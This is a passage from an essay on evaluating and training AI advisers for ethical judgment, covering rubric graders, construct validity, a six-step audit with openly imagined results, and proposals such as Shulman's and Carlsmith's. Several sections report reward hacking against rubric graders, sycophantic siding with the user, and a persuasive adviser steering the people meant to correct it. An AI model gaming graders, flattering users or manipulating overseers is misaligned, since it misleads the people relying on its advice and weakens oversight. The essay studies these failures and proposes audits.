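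Perelman agrees that students won't write like BABEL and concludes that the detector solves the wrong problem. Students can still memorize rare words and pad their paragraphs. An earlier ETS study replaced up to 5% of an essay's words with longer, rarer synonyms, and 80% to 90% of scores didn't change. Perelman thinks 5% is too few to settle the matter.

The human rater is a better safeguard than the detector because a person can notice tricks that the detector wasn't programmed to find. Rubric training usually lacks that safeguard, since the grader alone sets the reward for thousands of answers. A policy can also learn a phrase that raises its reward more easily than a student can memorize a word list.

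E-rater also gave inflated scores when nobody was trying to fool it. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*, Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024) had ten language models write 2,000 GRE essays. E-rater scored all ten models higher on average than trained human raters did. GPT-4o got 5.32 from e-rater and 4.67 from people, while the much weaker Llama got 4.04 and 1.82. They explain that e-rater's measures work well enough for human essays, but that the models combined almost perfect language with shallow meaning. Similarly, polished advice may be some sign of competence when a person writes it, but it can be a poor sign when a model does.

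### Construct validity

Specialists in educational measurement would say that e-rater's scores lacked construct validity. A construct is a quality that nobody can measure directly, such as writing ability or good judgment. A test has construct validity to the extent that its scores reflect the construct. A test can fall short by leaving out part of the construct, as e-rater did with meaning, or by rewarding something irrelevant, as it did with length.

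*Measuring what Matters* (2025) describes several ways to check whether a test measures the quality it is meant to measure. The test should cover every important aspect of that quality, and its scores should predict future performance. They should also correlate with other tests of the same quality, and only with those. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives an example of the last point. If scores on one mathematics benchmark correlate no more strongly with scores on another than with scores on a geography quiz, it's hard to argue that either benchmark measures mathematical skill in particular. Likewise, if an adviser's rubric score correlates more strongly with the polish of its prose than with its results on other tests of judgment, the rubric is probably measuring polish.

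In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for a grader. Its verdict must stay the same when an edit leaves the relevant quality alone, and must change when a small edit alters that quality. They tested seven graders in four fields. Graders that scored 0.945 on the first condition scored only 0.319 on the second. A test that changes only the style of an answer would miss this weakness.

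Chen and colleagues also built simple predictors that use only the surface form of the answers. These matched 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. A grader can therefore agree with people fairly often without taking the content of the answers into account.

### How well the premises hold now

Newer graders resist the crudest tricks, which weakens the first premise. Walsh and Ivan's *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (2026) tested a scoring system built on GPT-5 models that marks short answers about workplace and personal situations from 1 to 5. Pasting in a second copy of each answer lowered the average score from 3.11 to 2.82. Restating the scenario made answers 77% longer but barely changed the average (3.12), and random errors in up to 30% of the characters had little effect.

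Adding one stock sentence, a promise to act in a "respectful, non-confrontational, and non-judgmental manner", did raise the average to 3.28. The gain is small and the sentence adds some content, but it would suit almost any question, so a policy in training could easily learn to use it everywhere. Walsh and Ivan work for a testing company and designed their system to ignore writing quality, so other graders may be easier to exploit. For modern graders, the first premise may be less about length than about phrases that express the right attitude.

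The second premise has the most support, because models have exploited their graders' errors in several training runs. Roy and colleagues had a model write answers designed to score well on a rubric criterion while defeating its purpose, and 46.4% of the attempts succeeded. Repairing the rubrics reduced this to 36.0%. Agreement between graders hardly changed, so it would have been a poor guide to the problem. They didn't train a policy on these rubrics, so their results don't show how many of the flaws a policy would learn to exploit.

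The third premise is the least tested. It fits Google DeepMind's tournament of arguments, in which training made "must" and "should" more common but barely changed how often the policy sided with the narrator. But a model may already have better judgment than its answers show, since Zhu and Lazar found that models can list many moral considerations that they leave out of their ordinary answers. If so, training might bring out judgment as easily as it changes style.

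A developer could test this by saving copies of the policy throughout a run. The grader would score each copy's answers twice, once as written and once after another model had rewritten them all in one plain style. If the third premise is right, scores for the original answers should rise early, and scores for the rewritten answers should rise later or not at all.

The argument's conclusion would be wrong for a particular run if most of the gain survived such rewriting and the grader reliably detected damaged content. It would be wrong more generally if higher rubric scores regularly went with better forecasts and with the preferences of experts who hadn't seen the rubric. Experts preferred the trained model's research plans in 70% of comparisons, which is evidence of this kind, but it is only weak evidence about a different rubric for ethical advice.

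### Seeming wise and being wise

Human ratings can serve as a check on a model grader, but people can also mistake style for wisdom. Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes "The Ethicist", an advice column in the *New York Times*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports that 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and judged the model's more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and equally nuanced. GPT-4o also used more moral and positive language, which could explain part of its lead.

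Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, reduced the difference in style by showing GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example. They used 20 dilemmas published after the model's release, so the answers couldn't have been in its training data. Readers rated GPT-4's and Appiah's advice about equally useful. When they had to choose, they picked GPT-4's 57% of the time. People recruited online picked it 59.6% of the time, and a small panel of academics and clergy 55.5%, though the panel's preference could easily be due to chance.

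Labels also affect these choices. In a second experiment by Meincke and colleagues, 53.2% preferred Appiah's advice when they knew who had written it, and 46.3% did when they didn't. But people may recognize the source even without a label. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, found that people rated GPT-4's moral explanations above those of undergraduates on almost every quality. According to *The Psychologist*, when the researchers then revealed that a computer had written one explanation in each pair, about 80% of participants identified it more than half the time. Even with a 600-character limit, GPT-4's explanations were longer than the students', averaging 405 characters to 324. A published reply is titled *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025).

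Blind ratings can show which advice readers prefer without knowing its source. Their preferences matter because people may ignore good advice they find cold or confusing, but a preference doesn't show that the advice is right. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that a hurried reader might reject an answer Appiah had thought about for a long time. Terwiesch says in the same article that a persuasive adviser can convince people its advice is good.

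Using experts as raters reduces these problems but doesn't remove them. Nagl cites studies in which human graders gave higher marks for length, legible handwriting and legal jargon, so an audit of a trained adviser needs more than expert preferences.

### An audit for a trained adviser

This audit has six steps, all using questions the adviser didn't see in training. The thresholds are reasonable choices, not established standards, so a developer should set them before looking at any results.

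1. Match length and tone. Both versions of the adviser, trained and untrained, answer under the same word limit, and another model rewrites all the answers in one plain style. People check a sample for lost content. The adviser passes if at least half of its lead survives and the 95% confidence interval for the remaining lead is above zero. The developer should also report the original lead, because knowing what to leave out is part of good advice.

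2. Change style and content separately. One set of edits restyles the trained adviser's answers and leaves the content alone. Another damages the content and leaves the style alone, for example by changing the four months that the charity's reserves would last to nine. As in Chen and colleagues' study, models from different families should make the edits, check them and grade the results, and people should confirm which edits made an answer worse. The grader passes if it lowers the score of at least 80% of the damaged answers, and if restyling moves scores less than a quarter as much as damage does. If it fails, the developer needs a better grader and must repeat the first step.

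3. Reverse the user's framing. Each conflict appears once from each side, like the sister's and brother's accounts of their father's diagnosis. Some versions should include an emotional detail that has no bearing on the question, since Zhu and Lazar cite research in which such details shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%. The trained adviser passes if it supports both narrators significantly less often than the untrained one. Answers that avoid taking any position count as failures.

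4. Compare with a good prompt. The untrained model gets several excellent answers as examples, because four examples improved consistency more than training did in DeepMind's tournament. The trained adviser passes if experts prefer its advice significantly more than half the time. Failing doesn't show that the gain was only style, but it does suggest that a prompt could have produced it.

5. Ask outside experts. People who had no part in writing the rubric compare the trained and untrained models' answers from the first step, without knowing which is which. The adviser passes with at least 111 wins in 194 pairs. Afterwards the experts guess which answers came from the trained model, to show how blind the comparison really was.

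6. Check questions that later resolve. Both versions give probabilities for events that nobody can yet look up, such as whether a funder will renew a grant. The adviser passes if its Brier score is better and the 95% confidence interval for the improvement is above zero. This tests only forecasting, so it can't show whether the woman should tell her father the truth.

The expert comparison needs 194 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 60%, with the usual 5% significance level:

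$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4}\right)^2}{(0.6 - 0.5)^2} \approx 194$$

Detecting a win rate of 55% would take about 782 pairs, each from a different question. If three experts judged each of 65 pairs, the developer would have 195 verdicts, but verdicts on the same pair tend to agree. If their correlation were 0.3, the 195 verdicts would give only about as much information as 122 independent ones.

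Testing forecasts requires a larger sample. If the difference between the two Brier scores varies across questions with a standard deviation of 0.15, detecting an average improvement of 0.02 takes about 441 questions.

### An imagined result

Here is how the adviser whose score rose from 52 to 64 might do. All the figures are imagined.

| Step | Imagined result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Match length and tone | Lead falls from 12 points to 7 (interval 4 to 10) | Pass |
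| Change style and content separately | Grader lowers the score of 61% of damaged answers | Fail |
| The same test with a stricter grader | 84% of damaged answers score lower; restyling moves scores a fifth as much as damage | Pass |
| Match length and tone again, with the stricter grader | Lead falls from 9 points to 5 (interval 2 to 8) | Pass |
| Reverse the framing | Supports both narrators in 45 of 100 conflicts before training and 43 after | Fail |
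| Compare with a good prompt | Trained adviser wins 101 of 194 pairs | Fail |
| Ask outside experts | Trained adviser wins 118 of 194 pairs | Pass |
| Check questions that later resolve | Brier score improves from 0.221 to 0.219 (interval for the improvement −0.012 to 0.016) | Fail |

If the developer had stopped after the first step, the 7-point lead would have looked reliable, even though the grader missed more than a third of the damaged answers. The trained adviser still leads under the stricter grader, but by less, and the experts also prefer it when style is matched. So training probably improved the content of the advice.

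But there's little sign that training improved the adviser's judgment. A few good examples in the prompt worked about as well as training, and any improvement in forecasting was too small to detect. The adviser still tends to agree with whoever is asking, so the woman and her brother could each get a well-argued case for what they already wanted to do.

The developer could truthfully say that experts prefer the new advice, but not that the adviser has become wiser. The developer might next add a criterion that penalizes accepting a one-sided account, then train and audit the adviser again. The second audit should use new conflicts, because the adviser might learn to write "your brother may see this differently" and still take the sister's side.

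## Proposals to train wisdom and the case against them

An audit can show that experts prefer a trained adviser's answers, or that the adviser still sides with whoever is asking. To judge whether the adviser has become wiser, a developer also needs an account of what wisdom is, and proponents of training wisdom have offered several.

### What proponents mean by wisdom

In 2024 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, ran an essay competition on automating wisdom and philosophy. Delaney's *Tentatively against making AIs 'wise'* quotes the competition's working definition of wisdom as "thinking/planning which is good at avoiding large-scale errors". By that standard, an adviser could tell the charity director exactly how long her reserves would last and still be unwise if it missed a larger error, such as opening any new site when another charity two streets away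 has empty rooms.

AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* summarizes the best of the 90 entries. Rudolf Laine, who won the top prize, argues that much of wisdom is stored experience. A person can solve a problem by searching through the options on the spot or by applying lessons learned earlier. An old trustee who distrusts ten-year leases is probably applying such lessons. Laine thinks AI could help people avoid strategic errors by simulating a plan's consequences, but would struggle to correct a wrong paradigm, where people have misunderstood the whole problem.

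David Manley, a philosopher who judged the competition, objects that following inherited habits is only sometimes wise. People also copy their forebears out of superstition, and some ideas last only because they spread easily. Manley would consider the trustee wise if she can explain why her distrust still applies. Thane Ruthenis, who came second, treats wisdom as a set of rules of thumb about one's other rules of thumb. For example, a director might learn that her plans are too bold in the week after a large donation.

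Psychologists tend to assess wisdom by looking at how people reason, such as whether they admit the limits of what they know and consider how others in a dispute see it. In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi, Bengio and colleagues apply this approach to AI, focusing on metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking.

These definitions require different rewards. Humility and attention to other perspectives are visible in the text of an answer, so a grader can score them with a rubric, but a policy can also learn to fake them. Avoiding large errors is harder to fake, but the errors may take years to appear.

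### The case for training it

Several writers have made parts of the argument for training wisdom. Put together, it has five premises:

1. People will rely on AI advice for high-stakes decisions.
2. Ordinary training mostly improves skills that are easy to check.
3. Experts can recognize better judgment than they can produce.
4. A grader can carry that recognition through training.
5. The resulting judgment extends to new kinds of cases.

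Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the effects of advanced AI, told 80,000 Hours that during the COVID-19 pandemic, AI advisers could have shown governments that it was worth paying far more for early vaccines, or warned officials when their contact tracing was inadequate. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that politics is about power as well as knowledge, and that a president's opponents might ask the same adviser how to delay a vaccine until after the election. Shulman answered that politicians would look bad if they ignored an adviser everyone trusted, and could cite its advice to defend unpopular decisions. That only works if the public can tell which advisers deserve trust. But the first premise requires only that people act on what models tell them, and most participants in the British trial of GPT-4o said they had.

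The second premise fits the evidence that models lag in judgment, but scores on the Conceptual Reasoning Index are rising anyway. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, suggests that philosophical skill may come with general intelligence, as it did for humans, who evolved under selection for reproduction and ended up able to do philosophy. Shulman makes a similar point about forecasting, noting that an agent that writes software has to predict whether the software will crash. Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, agrees that the ability will probably arrive eventually but points out that people may need it sooner, while they are still working out how to make advanced AI safe. Bentham's Bulldog also concedes that better reasoning might only make a model's beliefs more consistent, which doesn't help if the beliefs it starts from are wrong.

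In support of the third premise, Bentham's Bulldog says that recognizing that Derek Parfit did very good philosophy is easier than doing philosophy at his level. A commenter at Forethought, the research group that published the essay, replied that this is "not at all obvious". Experts agreed closely about arguments after discussing them, and attorneys ranked legal answers well in pairs, but neither study tested whether people can rank work that is better than their own. Wisdom may be especially hard to recognize because, as Leong says in *An Overview of "Obvious" Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors*, confirming it usually takes many kinds of situations over a long time. A defender can reply that even a small gap between recognizing good work and producing it is enough to start with, because training could at least bring a model up to the limit of what experts can assess.

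The fourth premise looks weakest, given how policies have gamed rubrics. Leong expects Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once someone optimizes for it, to cause more trouble with wisdom than with most targets, because people disagree about what is wise and the wording of their questions often reveals the answer they want. Leong proposes defenses including a second model that flags sycophantic or manipulative answers and a classifier that looks for sycophancy in the policy's internal activity, and suggests combining all the defenses and hoping they are enough. Somewhat encouragingly, the grader stopped giving top marks to worthless critiques after training on expert ratings, although its developers hadn't yet trained a policy against it.

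Carlsmith's essay is mostly about the fifth premise. Philosophers sometimes work out how a familiar concept applies to an unfamiliar case, and AI will produce many unfamiliar cases. There may be no single correct way to do this. Two people who agree about every ordinary case of honesty can disagree about a new one. Carlsmith replies that a model's concept of honesty needs to match ours only in the cases that matter, and that borderline cases often matter less because they are borderline. That is true of whether a hot dog is a sandwich, but a borderline case of honesty can still matter, as it does for the woman deciding what to tell her father.

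If each premise independently had an 80% chance of being true, the whole case would have about a 33% chance. Bentham's Bulldog gives odds of about 60% to a different claim, that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. The practical proposals are meant to improve the case's odds by relying less on one premise or another.

### Four routes

| Route | What the model learns from | What has to be true |
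|---|---|---|
| Imitation | The words of people the developer considers wise | The model copies their reasoning as well as their style |
| Ladder of graders | Grades from philosophers, then from earlier models | Each grader can judge work better than its own |
| Selected methods | Results on questions with known answers | Methods that work there also work in ethics |
| Human-like philosophy | Examples and grades from the best human thinkers, later with AI help | The model uses the skill even when nobody can check |

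Rubric training is closest to what Leong calls the direct approach, which trains a model on human demonstrations and feedback about what is wise. Leong would rather train models to imitate particular wise people, ideally without any reinforcement learning. One reason is that an imitation is easier to check. If a model imitates a retired charity director, the developer can ask her whether she would say what the model said. If the person has died, the developer can hold back some of their writing from training and test the model on it.

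Leong also thinks the incentives are safer, because a model that games this target learns to convince people that the director would say something, which is less dangerous than learning to convince them that it's true. One person's outlook may be more coherent than a blend of several. Warren Buffett may be wise about getting rich and the Dalai Lama about spiritual life, but a mixture of their advice could be foolish.

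Leong describes these assessments as "hot-takes", and Linh Chi Nguyen, another of the competition's judges, wasn't convinced that imitation is the best approach. The wisest people may refuse to take part. A model may also learn the director's phrasing long before it learns her sense of which plans will fail. In medicine, imitation did much worse than rubric training in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments but better in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*.

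Bentham's Bulldog describes a process that relies more heavily on grading. Philosophers grade models on how well they reason, regardless of their conclusions, and developers train the models to do better. Once the models surpass most philosophers, they grade the next generation, which grades the one after that. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Bentham's Bulldog for Forethought, doubts that this works well enough.

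Suppose, for example, that each generation scores 10 points higher than the last according to its graders. In the first generation, 8 of those points are real improvement, and that number halves with each later generation. After four generations, the reported gain is 40 points but the real gain is 15, and the real gain never reaches 16 however many generations follow. If every generation of graders were as good as the first, the real gain after four generations would be 32 points, but the reported scores would be the same.

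Bentham's Bulldog suggests training several lines of models and trusting the answers they converge on. But models from different companies often make the same grading mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The lines might also fail to converge, because an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian could be equally good philosophers.

Under Shulman's plan, developers would train models to follow different rules of reasoning, see which rules give the best answers to questions that people can check, and then apply those rules to harder questions. Nobody would have to grade philosophy. One rule might be to ask whether the verdict would change if the political sides were swapped. Shulman wants as few rules as possible, so that nobody can hide the desired answers in them. He would also train a model to deceive people while obeying the rules, to test whether the rules prevent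 deception.

Choosing among few sets of rules also reduces the role of luck. Suppose 100 sets all have a true accuracy of 70%, and developers test each on its own 400 questions. The luckiest will score about 76%. Testing that set again on new questions would expose the inflated score, but Shulman points out that large historical events provide few independent tests.

A harder problem is that two sets of rules could do equally well on every checkable question and still give different answers about ethics. One might tell the adviser to follow a strong intuition about a particular case, and the other to follow the general principle that conflicts with it. The choice could determine what the adviser tells the woman about her father, and no forecast or proof would show which rule is better. A commenter at Forethought suggested also testing the models on philosophical questions whose answers people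 are confident they know. This would help, but it reintroduces the human judgment that the plan was supposed to avoid.

Carlsmith's main contribution is to separate capability from disposition. A model has the capability if it can do philosophy in a way that people would endorse on reflection, and the disposition if it actually does so. Carlsmith expects disposition to be the harder part. Zhu and Lazar may have found a small example of the gap, since their models could list moral considerations that were missing from the models' own answers.

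Carlsmith calls the goal "human-like" because ethics may have no answers that every rational being would reach. To train models toward it, he would collect examples of people reasoning through live decisions, which he thinks are more useful than academic papers. The best human philosophers would grade the models' reasoning, and AI tools would later help people assess reasoning beyond their own level. Researchers would also observe models reflecting on their own views in a contained setting. This is a research program rather than a finished training method, and its early steps resemble rubric training. It also shares the difficulty of telling whether a model has a good disposition or is only performing well.

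### The case against

Delaney would prefer that nobody build wise AI yet. Delaney sees wisdom as mainly intuition, which is easy to state and hard to justify. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, combined a network that picked out promising moves without looking ahead with a search that worked through their consequences. Delaney compares wisdom to the network, which produced moves but no reasons for them. While people still have reason to doubt AI systems, Delaney wants those systems to resemble the philosopher Peter Singer, who works out what shared moral intuitions imply in steps that others can check. An AI like the Dalai Lama might have deeper insights, but people couldn't verify them.

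Part of this disagreement is about what "wisdom" means. Manley recommends Delaney's essay but thinks that wisdom requires reasoning that others can follow, so an AI like Singer could be wise. Delaney's practical demand is still reasonable. An adviser that tells the charity director to wait should show her how it got from £240,000 to four months. But the reasoning it shows may not be the reasoning that produced the advice. Delaney notes that people often invent justifications afterwards, and a model can do the same. If McDowell is right that nobody can write virtue down as a code, some good advice will also come with an incomplete explanation. For decisions that are hard to reverse, it still seems better to lose some of that advice than to follow an adviser nobody can check.

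Another objection is that nobody understands philosophy well enough to train a model to do it. Wei Dai's *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* compares AI philosophy with the hands in AI-generated pictures, which at the time often had four or six fingers. Good training examples were scarce for both, but hands are easier to fix because anyone can spot a sixth finger and developers can easily photograph more hands. Good philosophy takes a long time to produce, and it's hard to tell whether a model is getting better at it.

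Dai also warns that if AI only seemed to get better at philosophy, many more people might trust it to do philosophy, and they could be hard to dissuade. Almost nobody trusts it while it is plainly bad at the subject. Rubric training could easily create this false appearance of progress. Google DeepMind's tournament, for example, made a policy's verdicts firmer without making the policy more willing to disagree with the user.

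Dai thinks the safest course is to understand explicitly how philosophy works before relying on AI to do it. Bentham's Bulldog argues that people already know some philosophical truths, such as that logical positivism is false, and that AI could presumably copy whatever lets them know this. People did learn such truths without a theory of philosophy, but they had years to argue about them, while a grader has to judge an answer immediately.

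A persuasive adviser can do more harm than a clumsy one, especially if it can steer the people who are supposed to correct it. Carlsmith describes a model that is trying to avoid manipulating someone but can't settle what counts as manipulation by asking, because the way it asks would determine the answer. Suppose the adviser can predict that the woman will choose silence if it asks whether she wants to spare her father distress, and honesty if it asks whether he has a right to know. Presenting both considerations is fairer, but the adviser still must choose their order and wording.

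Such mistakes may also last. Finnveden warns in *Project ideas* that people with poor enough information may lose the judgment they would need to recover, particularly on ethical questions, where few objective standards exist. Leong thinks people would be more likely to accept advice uncritically from an AI trained to be wise than from an imitation of a known person. If so, advertising an adviser as wise makes its errors harder to notice.

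Even good advice could leave people dependent on it. Laine suggests that advanced AI may weaken the human cultural evolution that helped produce our stored experience. Trustees who have asked a model about every lease for twenty years may no longer be able to tell when it's wrong. Both the ladder and Carlsmith's approach need people with enough judgment to grade the models. A rubric could reward an adviser for asking the director what she thinks before it answers, although a director in a hurry might switch to one that doesn't ask.

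### What developers say about judgment

Anthropic and OpenAI both say they want their models to exercise judgment. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution, the document that describes how it wants its Claude models to think and behave. The previous version was a list of separate principles, while the new one also explains Anthropic's reasons, because the company thinks models need to understand them to use good judgment in new situations. Anthropic wants Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent". An article in Lawfare compares this to phronesis, Aristotle's term for practical wisdom.

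In the constitution, Anthropic accepts that relying on judgment comes "at some expense of predictability, transparency, and evaluability". It therefore favors clear rules where errors would be especially harmful, where a model's judgment may not be robust, or where people could exploit a lack of firm commitments. A rubric writer faces a similar choice between a veto and a holistic score.

According to Fortune (2026), Claude uses the constitution's principles to criticize and revise its own answers during training. Anthropic also has Claude use the document to write training conversations and rank possible responses. This resembles rubric grading because a model judges answers against a written standard, but the constitution doesn't assign points to particular qualities. Anthropic has published little about how closely those rankings match experts' views on hard moral or strategic questions.

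OpenAI revised its Model Spec, its equivalent document, on October 29, 2026. The company says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that more capable models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. The document is now organized around five values for models: being faithful to what people intend, minimizing harm, being honest and open, supporting people's agency, and showing care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, which is relevant to the worry about dependence.

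Faithfulness to intent is the foundational value, but it can support conflicting advice. The woman may want support for telling her father today and also want to do right by him. An adviser could become sycophantic by considering only her request, or presumptuous by considering only her deeper aims. A grader can't tell from the name of the value alone which answer deserves the higher score.

OpenAI has said that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Model Spec and that it is exploring training methods to help them internalize its principles, according to *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's method for measuring how well models follow an earlier version of the Spec. However, testing finished models doesn't reveal what earned a reward during training.

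The choice of examples matters too. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A model could learn all of those examples and still be unable to advise the woman and her brother.
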